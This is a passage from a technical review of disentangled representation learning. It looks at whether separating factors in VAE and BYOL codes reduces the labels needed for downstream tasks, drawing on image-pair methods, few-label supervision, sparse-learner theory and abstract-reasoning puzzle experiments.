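A linear example shows how this could work. Suppose size and position have orthogonal effects on the pixels, but size has a much stronger effect, so the best noise variances are 0.01 for size and 0.25 for position. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, both dimensions carry part of the size, and both need a variance of about 0.02. Precise dimensions are expensive under the penalty, so the loss for each image rises by

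$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{52^2}{100\times 4}\approx 0.96,$$

where 100 and 4 are the inverse variances and 52 is their average. Training therefore favours the separated code. If the two factors affected the pixels equally strongly, the rotation would cost nothing.

To test the explanation, Simon and colleagues gave a β-VAE more flexible noise that need not be independent across dimensions. The average DCI disentanglement score over ten seeds fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. More flexible noise should make the prior easier to match, so the scores should have risen if the prior were responsible for the separation. The result supports their account, although changing the noise may also have affected training in other ways.

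### Time and other extra variables

Information about when or where the data arose can also make the factors recoverable. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) attributes the failure to recover them to samples without "temporal or similar structure". Its solution is to observe an extra variable, such as the time segment or a class label, that changes the factors' distributions but leaves the factors independent of each other given its value.

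In the rotated example, suppose that size has variance 4 and position has variance 1 during one part of a video, and that these variances are swapped in another part. The rotated coordinates $w_1$ and $w_2$ then have a correlation of 0.6 in the first part and −0.6 in the second. These correlations cancel over the whole video, so the rotation can't be detected from the pooled frames, but anyone who knows which part each frame belongs to can see that $w_1$ and $w_2$ are not the factors.

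### Learning from pairs of images

Two frames from the same video often share most of their factors. In their study of image pairs, Locatello and colleagues use this overlap to train without labels. They model the second image of a pair as having the same values as the first for a random subset of the factors and newly drawn values for the other $k$. The training data does not indicate which factors changed.

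The paper proves that such pairs determine the factors, up to their order and individual scales. The proof assumes continuous, independent factors, a smooth and invertible mapping to images, unlimited data and a known $k$. It also assumes that, for each factor, there is some chance of drawing two pairs whose sets of unchanged factors overlap in only that factor. Taken literally, this excludes pairs that differ in just one of five factors, since any two sets of four unchanged factors overlap in at least three. Comparing more than two pairs would presumably fix the proof, and pairs with a single change gave the best results in practice.

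The practical method, Ada-GVAE, is a β-VAE with a step in the middle. For each pair, it works as follows.

1. Encode both images, which gives a mean and a variance for every dimension of each.
2. For every dimension $i$, compute how much the two distributions differ, $\delta_i=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z_i\mid x_1)\,\|\,q(z_i\mid x_2))$.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest difference, $\tau=\tfrac12(\max_i\delta_i+\min_i\delta_i)$. Treat the dimensions below it as shared.
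4. In the shared dimensions, replace both means by their average and both variances by theirs.
5. Draw a noisy code for each image, decode both, and apply the usual β-VAE loss to each.

For example, suppose the encoder has three dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The means are (0.3, −1.0, 0.8) for the first image and (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) for the second. The differences $\delta_i$ are 0.02, 4.5 and 0.18, so the threshold is 2.26. The method averages the first and third dimensions across the two images, giving means of 0.35 and 0.65, and leaves the second unchanged. The decoder now receives the same distribution for both images in the first and third dimensions, so only the second can carry what differs between them. If the second dimension also carried part of a factor the images share, that part would take up capacity needed to encode the difference.

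The threshold is only a rule of thumb. If the third factor had changed a little, the method would have averaged that change away. The method also assumes that at least one factor stayed the same.

Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs, including versions of older methods that need to know which factors changed. They chose among models by reconstruction error, without labels. The table compares Ada-GVAE's median scores with the highest median of the six unsupervised methods, when the number of changed factors varied randomly.

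| Data set | DCI: best unsupervised | DCI: Ada-GVAE | MIG: best unsupervised | MIG: Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| MPI3D | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The improvement in DCI was large on three data sets, moderate on MPI3D and negligible on SmallNORB. Ada-GVAE usually worked best with $\beta=1$, so the improvement seems to come from the pairs rather than from a stronger penalty. As more factors changed within each pair, its scores fell towards those of an ordinary β-VAE. The older methods did better when they were given the exact factor that had changed, but worse when several factors had changed and they were given only one.

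If poor separation caused the 2019 null result, these models should need fewer labels. The pair study repeated the 2019 downstream test but reports the results only in plots and text, without numerical accuracies. Ada-GVAE was competitive with the unsupervised models even when those were selected by their test accuracy, which gave them an advantage. Ada-GVAE models with lower reconstruction error were generally more accurate on the downstream test.

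That helps someone choosing a model without labels, but it doesn't show that disentanglement reduces the number of labels needed, because models that reconstruct images better probably also have more informative codes. The paper doesn't report the 2019 efficiency ratio for these predictions or compare how many labels are needed to reach a given accuracy. The first explanation of the null result is therefore still plausible but largely untested by this experiment.

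### A few factor labels

Labelling some images with their factor values is a more direct solution. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, and compared two ways of using either 100 or 1,000 labelled images.

One approach was to train models without labels and use the labelled images only to choose among them. Each choice was among 36 models, trained with six penalty strengths and six random seeds for each strength. Even when computed on only 100 labelled images, the MIG and DCI disentanglement scores ranked the models in much the same order as most scores computed on 10,000 images. The SAP score was less reliable, especially when a factor had many values.

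The other was to use 90% of the labelled images in training and the rest to choose a model. For each labelled image, the training objective includes an extra penalty,

$$R=-\sum_i\Big[v_i\log\sigma(r_i)+(1-v_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $v_i$ is the value of factor $i$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $r_i$ is the mean of dimension $i$, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. The penalty is lowest when dimension $i$ predicts factor $i$, so it assigns each factor a dimension and removes the freedom to rotate the code.

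With 100 labelled images, a method that trained on the labels came out best in 70.5% of trials, each with a randomly chosen data set and test score. Training on the labels still came out best in 64.8% of trials when every factor had at most five coarse values, and in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. With labels for only two factors, methods that did and did not train on the labels tied at 100 images, but training on them came out best in 62.6% of trials at 1,000. The researchers advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

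Models trained on the labels also often did better in the 2019 downstream test. So a small amount of supervision seems to produce better separated and more useful codes, at least on these four benchmarks.

### Counting all the labels

A hundred labeled images are 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D. Someone who pays for labels cares about the number of labels rather than the percentage, and the 2019 downstream test treated 100 labels as a small training set. The labels used to obtain the representation therefore have to be subtracted from any it saves later.

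They are also more expensive per image. A dSprites image has five factors, so labelling 100 images completely takes 500 answers, while a label for a shape classifier is a single answer. Let $m$ be the number of images labelled for the representation, $K$ the number of factors, $T$ the number of later tasks, and $s$ the average number of labels saved on each. If all answers cost the same, the representation pays for itself only when

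$$T s > K m .$$

With 100 images and five factors, a representation that reduces the labels for each task from 100 to 60 needs 13 tasks to break even. (Answering five questions about one image may be cheaper than answering one question about each of five images, which would lower this number.)

Whether labelling the factors saves labels later depends on the downstream task. If the task is to recognise shape, the 100 labelled images already include 100 shape labels, which could be used to train the classifier directly. Suppose someone uses 500 answers to improve the representation and another 100 to train a shape classifier. The fair comparison is with a classifier trained on 600 shape labels, using a representation learned without any. The few-labels study fairly compares two ways of using the same labelled images. But its downstream tasks are to predict those same factors, so its results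 don't show a saving over learning the representation without factor labels.

The calculation is more favourable when many later tasks use the same representation, or when the labels already exist. Labels from several ordinary tasks may also help separate the factors if each task depends on only a few of them, in which case nobody has to label the factors themselves.

Researchers can also use supervision that the label count leaves out. If a researcher inspects the models by eye and keeps the one that seems best, that judgement is a form of labelling, and Locatello and colleagues argue that it should be made explicit. The same applies to tuning settings on a labelled benchmark.

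Ada-GVAE needs no factor labels for training or model selection, so it requires no labelling at all if suitable pairs are available without it. In the experiments, the researchers made the pairs by changing known factor values. Video frames might provide pairs without labelling, but they won't always share as many factors as the method needs.

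## When the downstream learner can use separated factors

The unsupervised models of 2019 may not have reduced the number of labels needed because they separated the factors poorly. But some learners gain nothing even from well-separated factors. During training, a linear classifier that combines all ten dimensions of the code can undo a rotation that mixes the factors, so it may need the same number of labels whether or not they are separated.

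### Linearly equivalent codes

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, call a learned code linearly equivalent to the true factors if

$$\hat f(x)=L\,f(x)\quad\text{for every image } x,$$

where $f(x)$ lists the factors, $\hat f(x)$ is the code and $L$ is an invertible matrix. The code is disentangled if $L=DP$, where $P$ reorders the factors and $D$ rescales each one. With any other $L$, at least one dimension mixes factors. (This is a strict definition. It requires one dimension per factor, and it excludes a code that stores the logarithm of the size instead of the size.)

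Their first result is about maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable, as least squares and logistic regression do without a penalty. For any weights $W$ on the factors, the weights $WL^{-1}$ on the code give the same outputs, because $WL^{-1}\hat f(x)=Wf(x)$. The learner therefore picks from the same set of predictors by the same criterion, whichever code it uses. If the best weights are unique, the trained predictor gives the same output for every image with either code. This is true for any training set, so the two learning curves coincide and disentanglement saves no labels.

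The best weights are not always unique. With ten dimensions and eight labels, infinitely many sets of weights fit a least-squares problem perfectly. Practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights, and the kind of penalty affects which solution they get.

### Four learners on one target

Suppose two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each follow a standard normal distribution, and the target is $z_1$. One code stores the factors separately. The other stores $w_1$ and $w_2$, the coordinates after the 45-degree rotation that illustrated the impossibility theorem, so the target in this code is $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$.

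Ridge regression is least squares with an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Lasso instead uses an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of their absolute values. A one-split tree compares a single dimension with a threshold and predicts the average target on each side. The table shows what each learner does with unlimited data. Ridge minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, and lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.2 times the sum of their absolute values.

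| Learner | Separated code | Rotated code | Variance explained, separated | Variance explained, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | weights (1, 0) | weights (0.71, 0.71) | 100% | 100% |
| Ridge | weights (0.83, 0) | weights (0.59, 0.59) | 97% | 97% |
| Lasso | weights (0.80, 0) | weights (0.51, 0.51) | 96% | 92% |
| One-split tree | splits $z_1$ at 0 | splits $w_1$ or $w_2$ at 0 | 64% | 32% |

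Rotation doesn't affect ridge because ridge penalizes squared weights, and the squares of 0.71 and 0.71 add up to 1, as do those of 1 and 0. Lasso penalizes absolute values, which add up to 1.41 after rotation instead of 1, so it shrinks the rotated weights more and its error doubles. The tree explains half as much after rotation. If it only has to predict whether $z_1$ is positive, it is always right on the separated code and right 75% of the time on the rotated one.

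Rotation hurts lasso more as the number of dimensions grows. If a rotation spreads the target evenly over 100 uncorrelated dimensions, each needs a weight of 0.1. The squared weights still add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 10, and lasso at the strength used here would set every weight to zero.

However, the rotated code is better for some targets. If the target is $z_1-z_2$, which equals $\sqrt2\,w_1$, lasso needs two dimensions of the separated code but only one of the rotated code. The separated code is better for lasso and trees when the tasks are about individual factors.

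### Sparse predictors for sparse tasks

Lachapelle and colleagues generalise this to sparse tasks, which depend on only $\ell$ of $m$ factors. With unlimited data, the best weights on a linearly equivalent code are $WL^{-1}$. These weights use exactly $\ell$ dimensions if the code is disentangled, but usually more if it is mixed, because multiplying by $L^{-1}$ spreads them out.

If the predictor may use at most $\ell$ dimensions, it overfits less on either code, since there are fewer predictors to choose from. On the disentangled code the restriction does no harm, because the best predictor is still allowed. On the mixed code it may exclude the best predictor, and more labels can't remove the resulting error. This argument establishes the direction of the effect but gives no formula for the number of labels saved.

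They measured the effect in a simulation with 100 factors, drawn from a normal distribution in which factors $i$ and $j$ had a correlation of $0.9^{|i-j|}$. The label was a weighted sum of the factors plus noise with variance 0.04. They drew the weights from a standard normal distribution and set some to zero, so that between 5% and 80% of the factors affected the label. The separated code was the list of true factors, and the mixed code was that list multiplied by a random orthogonal matrix. They trained lasso and ridge on 25 to 150 labels and set the penalty by five-fold cross-validation. They then tested on 1,000 new examples and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

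When 5% of the factors mattered, lasso on the separated code explained more than half of the variance in the labels after training on 25 examples, while every other combination of method and code explained almost none. Lasso reached its best performance with 50 labels on the separated code and 150 on the mixed code. Ridge performed the same on both. The advantage of the separated code shrank as more factors became relevant, and by 150 labels all the methods were about equally good.

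So the saving required a separated code, a sparse predictor, a sparse task and few labels, all together. The need for few labels makes sense because the mixed code has 100 weights to estimate. With more labels than weights and so little noise, even ordinary least squares should recover them almost exactly.

This simulation gives much cleaner evidence for the original expectation than a comparison of trained encoders, because its two codes contain the same information and differ only by an orthogonal transformation. A threefold reduction in labels is also large. But the simulation has no images or encoder, and its labels are linear in the factors by construction, so it mainly confirms that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold.

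### How the cost of irrelevant dimensions grows

Ng (2004) had already studied the same difference between learners in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, without reference to disentanglement. He considered tasks in which only $r$ of $n$ input features matter. He proved that logistic regression with an L1 penalty can learn them with a number of labels proportional to $\log n$ times a polynomial in $r$ and the other relevant quantities, such as the desired accuracy.

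His other theorem concerns rotationally invariant learners, whose predictions stay the same if one rotates all the training and test inputs together. For every such learner, there is a task whose label depends only on whether the first feature exceeds a threshold, yet the learner needs at least on the order of $n/\varepsilon$ labels to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. Intuitively, the learner treats the first feature like any other direction in the space, so it has to search all of them.

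Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies $n$ by 100 but $\log n$ only by 3. These are growth rates with unknown constants, though, and the second is a worst case, so they don't predict how many labels a particular task needs.

Many popular learners are rotationally invariant. Ng lists logistic regression with an L2 penalty or none, support vector machines with most kernels, and neural networks trained by backpropagation, provided their random starting weights favour no direction. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty, naive Bayes and decision trees that split on one feature at a time are not rotationally invariant. Researchers who expected disentanglement to save labels rarely limited that expectation to learners that are not rotationally invariant. Higgins and colleagues, for instance, based their argument on a simple linear classifier, and whether that classifier can benefit depends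 on its penalty.

In Ng's experiments with 100 labels and a single relevant feature, the L1 version still had a very low error with 1,000 features, while the L2 version's error quickly approached chance (50%). He also tried a task in which every feature mattered but each had half the weight of the one before. The L1 version was again clearly better with many features. This suggests that a sparse learner can benefit from a code that only roughly concentrates a factor in a few dimensions.

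Ng also points out that any learner becomes rotationally invariant if independent component analysis (ICA) processes its inputs first. So when ICA can recover the factors, lasso would do equally well on a separated code and a rotated one. In that case, someone with plenty of unlabelled images could need fewer labels even without a disentangled encoder, as long as the encoder's code is a linear mixture of the factors.

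### Sparse tasks can also separate the factors

Lachapelle and colleagues also proved a converse, in which sparse predictors produce the disentangled code. Many tasks share one encoder, but each has its own linear predictor, which may use no more of the encoder's dimensions than the task has relevant factors. If the predictors can fit every task perfectly under this restriction, the encoder must be disentangled. The proof assumes, among other things, infinitely many tasks and unlimited data for each.

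1. The label in each task depends on the factors through weighted sums, and its distribution determines the values of those sums.
2. The factors and the tasks' weights vary enough to cover all $m$ directions.
3. Among tasks that use the same factors, the weights vary so much that no fixed combination of them is zero with positive probability.
4. For every factor, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others.

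The first two conditions only make the code linearly equivalent to the factors. The paper includes a counterexample that shows why the third is needed. Suppose there are three factors and the only tasks are to predict $z_1+z_2$, $z_1+z_3$ and $z_2+z_3$. A code $u$ with

$$z_1=3u_1-u_2-u_3,\qquad z_2=-u_1+u_2+3u_3,\qquad z_3=u_1+3u_2+u_3$$

mixes all three factors in every dimension. Yet the three targets are $2u_1+2u_3$, $4u_1+2u_2$ and $4u_2+4u_3$, so each needs just two dimensions, as it would with the separated code. A task with different weights exposes the mixing. For example, $z_1+2z_2$ equals $u_1+u_2+5u_3$, which takes three dimensions.

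The fourth condition fails if, say, every task that uses shape also uses colour. A code that stores shape plus colour in one dimension and colour in another is just as sparse as the separated code, so sparsity doesn't favour either code. Failure is unlikely with many varied tasks. If there are six factors, each independently relevant to a task with probability one half, the paper's bound on the chance of failure is $30\times0.75^{T}$, where $T$ is the number of sets of relevant factors. For $T=30$, the bound is about 0.5%.

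Unlike the theorem about image pairs, this one allows the factors to be dependent and the mapping from factors to images to be non-invertible. But it needs labels for many tasks, and those labels count towards the total number of labels unless they already exist.

To test the idea, Lachapelle and colleagues built regression tasks from Shapes3D in which each of the six factors was relevant with probability one half. They replaced the limit on dimensions with a lasso penalty, which is easier to optimise. For some penalty strengths, the method recovered the factors well even when they were strongly correlated. Ridge followed by ICA did much worse on strongly correlated factors because ICA assumes independence. Lachapelle and colleagues left open how to choose the penalty strength without knowing the factors.

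They also tried sparse predictors on miniImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs from a few examples, with 16,000 features and at most 25 labelled images per task. The sparse predictors were about as accurate as ordinary ones and used only a fraction of the features. With so few labels, they might be expected to be more accurate if the features were well separated and each task depended on only a few of them. But nobody knows the true factors of these photographs, so it is hard to say which condition failed.

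### Applying the theory to the 2019 tests

In the 2019 experiment, Locatello and colleagues used scikit-learn's cross-validated logistic regression, which has an L2 penalty by default, according to its reference page, *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegressionCV*. If they kept the default, the classifier was rotationally invariant, so rotating the code could not have changed its accuracy. The boosted trees are not rotationally invariant, so they could benefit from separated factors.

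The table compares the tests with the simulation that showed a saving.

| Condition | Simulation, 25 labels | 2019, logistic regression, 100 labels | 2019, boosted trees, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated code | the true factors | rarely, best on Shapes3D | rarely, best on Shapes3D |
| Learner favours few dimensions | yes (lasso) | probably not (L2) | yes |
| Dimensions the task needs | 5 of 100 | 1 of 10 at best | 1 of 10 at best |
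| Labels per dimension | 0.25 | 10 | 10 |

The tasks were suitable because each was about a single factor. The main problem, shown in the last row, is that the advantage in the simulation had disappeared by 1.5 labels per dimension, while the 2019 efficiency score starts at 10. With only nine irrelevant dimensions, even an ideal code may not have saved many labels.

However, labels were scarcer than this ratio suggests, because the linear classifier has a separate set of weights for each value of a factor. With ten dimensions and 32 horizontal positions, it has 320 weights to fit from 100 labels, not counting intercepts. Disentanglement may therefore have had some room to reduce the number of labels needed for factors with many values.

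Unused dimensions also complicate the comparison. In a VAE their means are close to 0, so logistic regression would need large weights to use them, which an L2 penalty discourages. For logistic regression, a ten-dimensional code with five active dimensions is therefore more like a five-dimensional one. Trees are unaffected by the scale of a dimension, so they have to choose splits from all ten.

The theory fits the exception on Shapes3D fairly well, since the exception appeared only with boosted trees and on the data set where the models separated the factors best. The overlap between the DCI score and the boosted trees can't fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared with MIG, which uses no trees. MIG rewards a large gap between a factor's most informative dimension and the next, and a single split can exploit that gap.

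Still, this is an after-the-fact explanation for one data set, and parts of it are uncertain. The proofs by Lachapelle and colleagues cover linear predictors, not boosted trees, which can approximate a diagonal boundary by combining many splits. The theory also assumes that codes differ by a linear transformation, but a VAE can mix factors nonlinearly, in which case logistic regression might benefit from separation after all. The weaker relationship on Cars3D is also hard to explain this way because the models there separated the factors poorly.

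Rotating the best Shapes3D codes and retraining both classifiers would test the explanation. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty should be as accurate as before, apart from small numerical differences. The trees should need more labels. If they don't, the exception must have another cause, such as differences in informativeness.

### Usefulness relative to a family of tasks

*Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) develops a more general theory of when a representation is useful for later tasks. It starts from a family of future tasks and treats two images as equivalent if every task in the family has the same answer for both. A representation must keep the resulting groups of images distinct. If the tasks are to recognise hearts and to recognise large shapes, there are four groups. Adding a task about whether the shape is red makes eight. A representation that discards colour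 is sufficient for the first two tasks, but no classifier can use it to tell whether the shape is red.

A code can preserve the distinctions and still fail a downstream learner, because one decision rule has to work for all images. Suppose a code stores size in the first dimension for half of the images and in the second for the rest, with no indication of which is which. Someone who knows where each image's size is stored can read it off, but a single classifier can't. Meng and colleagues tested this by applying invertible changes of coordinates to a trained encoder's output. Their reuse score was 0.4096 with the original coordinates and 0.4099 when they applied the same change to every image. It fell to 0.3449 when they divided the images between two changes, and to 0.0154 when each image had its own. Undoing the changes restored the original score.

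Disentanglement is neither of these two requirements. If the downstream rule can be any function, a shared invertible change of coordinates doesn't affect whether a suitable rule exists, so a mixed code is as good as a separated one. This is still true for a restricted class of rules if the class can absorb the change. Linear predictors can absorb a rotation and one-split trees can't, which agrees with the four-learner example. However, the result only covers whether a good rule exists, not whether a learner can find it from a few labels.

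In their experiments with few labels, the effect of an extra training objective depended on the choice of tasks. They trained some encoders on a source task alone and others with the extra objective, to keep a chosen set of distinctions easy to recover. On new tasks that depended on those distinctions, the extra objective raised the reuse score by 0.17 on average with 1 to 16 labelled examples per group. With full supervision the gain was 0.02, and its confidence interval included zero. On a different family of tasks, using Shapes3D images, the extra objective lowered the score with few labels from 0.641 to 0.604, although all the encoders had perfect validation accuracy on the source task.

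These experiments vary which distinctions are easy to recover, not whether each has its own dimension, so they don't test disentanglement directly. But they do cast doubt on averaging over tasks. The 2019 efficiency score averages accuracy over all the factors of a data set, which assumes that a user cares about each factor equally. An encoder that isolates shape and scrambles everything else would get a mediocre average, but it might be the best choice for someone who only wants to recognise hearts from a few labels.

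## Abstract reasoning puzzles and the role of accessible information

The strongest experimental evidence that disentanglement reduces the number of labels a task needs comes from visual puzzles that involve several factors and several images at once. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to solve these puzzles from the codes of many different VAEs. The networks learned faster from the more disentangled codes. Locatello was an author of both this study and the one that reported the null result, also in 2019.

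### One puzzle

The puzzles imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Eight images fill a three-by-three grid except for the bottom right corner, and the solver picks the missing image from six candidates. In each puzzle, one, two or three factors stay constant along every row, but their values can differ between rows.

| | First image | Second image | Third image |
|---|---|---|---|
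| Row 1 | red wall, cube, small | red wall, cube, large | red wall, cube, medium |
| Row 2 | green wall, ball, large | green wall, ball, small | green wall, ball, large |
| Row 3 | blue wall, cylinder, small | blue wall, cylinder, small | ? |

Wall colour and shape are constant along the rows, so the missing image must show a blue wall and a cylinder. Size is free to vary, as the first two rows show, although it looks constant in the third. To make a wrong candidate, the program takes the right answer, changes one of the constant factors and resamples the free ones. A wrong candidate might show a cube in front of a blue wall, and a solver that checks only the wall colour can't rule it out.

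Van Steenkiste and colleagues built abstract reasoning puzzles from Shapes3D and from a modified version of dSprites that leaves out rotation and adds six object colours and five shades of grey for the background. They also reduced the number of sizes, positions and viewing angles so that a person could tell the values apart.

### The relation network

The solver is a relation network, an architecture that other researchers had designed for this kind of puzzle. It processes each candidate $a$ as follows.

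1. A frozen encoder turns the eight given images and the candidate into nine codes, $e_1,\dots,e_9$.
2. A first small network, $g$, reads the codes two at a time. The solver adds up its outputs over all pairs.
3. A second small network, $f$, turns the sum into a score,

$$\text{score}(a)=f\Big(\sum_{i<j} g(e_i,e_j)\Big).$$

The solver picks the candidate with the highest score. Only $f$ and $g$ learn from the puzzles, and each puzzle's label is the correct candidate.

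The 360 encoders, with ten dimensions each, covered every combination of the six VAE methods from the 2019 null result, six penalty strengths, five random seeds and two data sets. For each encoder, van Steenkiste and colleagues trained relation networks with ten different settings, 3,600 networks in total, and averaged the ten accuracies. Every training step used 32 newly generated puzzles, so the networks almost never saw a puzzle twice.

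### Faster learning from disentangled codes

Up to 20,000 training steps, an encoder's BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with puzzle accuracy on both data sets. DCI disentanglement correlated slightly less strongly, and MIG and SAP correlated only weakly. When van Steenkiste and colleagues divided the encoders into four groups by FactorVAE score, the more disentangled groups were more accurate throughout training, which is evidence that disentanglement reduces the number of labels needed.

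The correlation faded with more training. After 100,000 steps, none of the disentanglement scores correlated strongly with accuracy, and the VAE's reconstruction error predicted it much better. That makes sense if a neural network can eventually learn to use a mixed code but can't recover information that the code has lost.

The two 2019 studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The null result concerned a ratio of accuracies, whereas the puzzle study measured accuracy itself. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the data sets behind the puzzles, more disentangled models had also been at least somewhat more accurate at predicting single factors. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the difference in measures rather than the difficulty of the task.

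In their study of image pairs, Locatello and colleagues repeated the Shapes3D experiment with codes from Ada-GVAE. Encoders with a lower reconstruction loss did better, but again only at low sample sizes. The researchers counted this as support for the earlier finding, but the correlation is with reconstruction loss, not with a disentanglement score. The two may be related for Ada-GVAE, because it has to reconstruct both images after averaging the dimensions it treats as shared, which is hard to do well when the dimensions mix factors.

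### 640,000 labelled puzzles

Van Steenkiste and colleagues use "few-sample regime" to mean up to 20,000 steps, or 640,000 labelled puzzles at 32 per step. Even their earliest correlations, computed at 1,000 steps, come after 32,000 labelled puzzles.

A set of 640,000 labeled puzzles can therefore count as small, though it is 64 times the 10,000 labels that counted as many in the single-factor test. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost 1,800 hours to label that many puzzles.

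This doesn't make the finding wrong. A puzzle is much harder than naming a colour, and its label, one choice out of six, gives little information about which factors matter. But the study doesn't show that someone with a hundred labels would benefit from a disentangled representation. Van Steenkiste and colleagues also note that every puzzle is new, which avoids overfitting. With a small fixed set of puzzles, overfitting would probably be the main problem, and disentanglement might help more or less than it did here.

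### Why comparing images might favour separated codes

Van Steenkiste and colleagues suggest that the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores did best because both measure what happens to a code when one factor stays fixed and the others vary. Solving a puzzle requires something similar, since the solver has to notice that two images share a factor but differ in everything else.

Comparing two images' codes one number at a time reveals which factors the images share if the code is separated, but can mislead if it is mixed. The codes for size and position from the start of the report are an example. In the separated code, a small shape on the left is (−1, −1) and a small shape on the right is (−1, 1). The first number stores size, so the match there shows that the shapes are the same size. The mixed code stores size plus position and size minus position, so the same two images become (−2, 0) and (0,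 −2), and both numbers differ even though the size is the same. A small shape on the left and a large one on the right, (−2, 0) and (2, 0), have the same second number even though they share neither factor.

Puzzles also magnify small differences in how accurately a network reads the factors. Suppose solving a puzzle takes nine correct readings and errors are independent. A network that reads each factor correctly 95% of the time gets all nine right in 63% of puzzles, while one that is correct 99% of the time does so in 91%.

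However, neither argument shows that each factor needs its own dimension. The relation network doesn't have to compare codes one dimension at a time, because the first layer of $g$ can add the two numbers of the mixed code to recover the size. Ng counted such networks among the rotationally invariant learners, and rotating all nine codes in the same way only rotates the network's input, so in theory it should learn equally fast from a rotated code. (In practice the invariance is approximate, since these networks used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.)

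The magnifying effect applies to anything that makes factors easier to read, including having more information about them. If separation helped the relation network, that was probably because the less disentangled VAEs mixed the factors nonlinearly, which one linear layer can't undo. In that case, a code that mixes the factors only linearly should work just as well.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues tried to rule out the amount of information in the codes as the cause of differences in accuracy. The reconstructions were mostly good, so they expected these differences to reflect how the codes stored information. Among the half of the encoders with the best final accuracy, the FactorVAE score still correlated strongly with early accuracy, while a lower reconstruction error helped little. But a good reconstruction only shows that a deep decoder can recover the information, not how easily a smaller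 network could. That ease can vary between codes for reasons other than how well they separate the factors.

### Codes from a method that doesn't seek disentanglement

Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, repeated the experiment with a second family of encoders. They trained 360 VAEs as before and 360 encoders with BYOL ("bootstrap your own latent"), a method that isn't designed to separate factors and has no decoder. BYOL makes two altered copies of each image, for example by flipping it, blurring it or changing its colours. One network receives one copy and learns to predict a second network's output for the other. The second network's weights are a slowly moving average of the first's. This averaging and the extra prediction step together keep the networks from producing the same output for every image.

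Nai and colleagues trained ten reasoning models for each of the 720 encoders, or 7,200 in total. Five were relation networks and five were transformers, which read the nine codes as a sequence. They trained each model for 10,000 steps with 32 puzzles per step, a tenth of the earlier study's training.

They mainly compared disentanglement using MED, a score that Cao, Nai and colleagues introduced in *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022). MED applies DCI's aggregation rule to mutual information. Older scores are misleading for long codes. On dSprites, an untrained network with a 1,000-dimensional code got a FactorVAE score of 61.4, close to the scores of many trained VAEs. MIG and SAP tend to be too low for long codes because no single dimension stands out.

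The table shows the best encoder of each family, with accuracy averaged over five reasoning models. Guessing would give 16.7%.

| Puzzles | Reasoning model | VAE: accuracy | VAE: MED | BYOL: accuracy | BYOL: MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | relation network | 84.8% | 0.60 | 87.1% | 0.13 |
| Shapes3D | transformer | 87.0% | 0.68 | 88.0% | 0.12 |
| modified dSprites | relation network | 68.7% | 0.29 | 72.2% | 0.13 |
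| modified dSprites | transformer | 66.4% | 0.29 | 78.1% | 0.13 |

BYOL scored higher in every row despite much lower disentanglement, but three of its four leads were small. In the first row, the five relation networks trained on the best BYOL code had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the 2.3-point lead could easily be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that BYOL's codes were at least about as good. The best encoders of the two families also learned at similar speeds on Shapes3D, with BYOL slightly ahead early on. A related method, SimSiam, reached 85.1% with the relation network on Shapes3D.

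### The difference in code length

The VAE codes had 10 dimensions, and the BYOL codes had 32, 64, 128 or 256. For each pair of images, the relation network therefore received 20 numbers from a VAE or 64 to 512 from BYOL.

Longer codes tend to be easier to use, whatever method produced them. *DCI-ES* compares plain autoencoders of different sizes on MPI3D. Going from 10 to 100 dimensions added almost no information about the factors (informativeness rose from 0.99 to 1.0) but made it much easier to extract (explicitness rose from 0.72 to 0.90). BYOL's results may be due as much to the length of its codes as to its training method.

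Matching the code lengths would be awkward. Cao and colleagues found that VAEs become less disentangled with much longer codes, and that BYOL does worse on their measures with short ones. One could compress the BYOL codes to ten dimensions afterwards, but Nai and colleagues don't report such a test.

A code with a low overall MED can still contain well-separated dimensions. Cao and colleagues picked the two most disentangled dimensions for each dSprites factor from a 1,000-dimensional BYOL code. This subset had a MED of 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the best ten-dimensional VAE method. A neural network could learn to rely on such a subset. On Shapes3D, however, the BYOL subset had a MED of 0.20, compared with 0.56 for the best VAE method, so well-separated dimensions probably don't explain BYOL's success there.

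### Linear readout as the better predictor

Nai and colleagues propose that the good codes had informativeness in common, rather than disentanglement. They measured informativeness mainly as the accuracy of logistic regression in predicting each factor from the code, after training on 10,000 labelled images. On Shapes3D, the average accuracy was 96.6% for BYOL and 78.0% for the VAEs.

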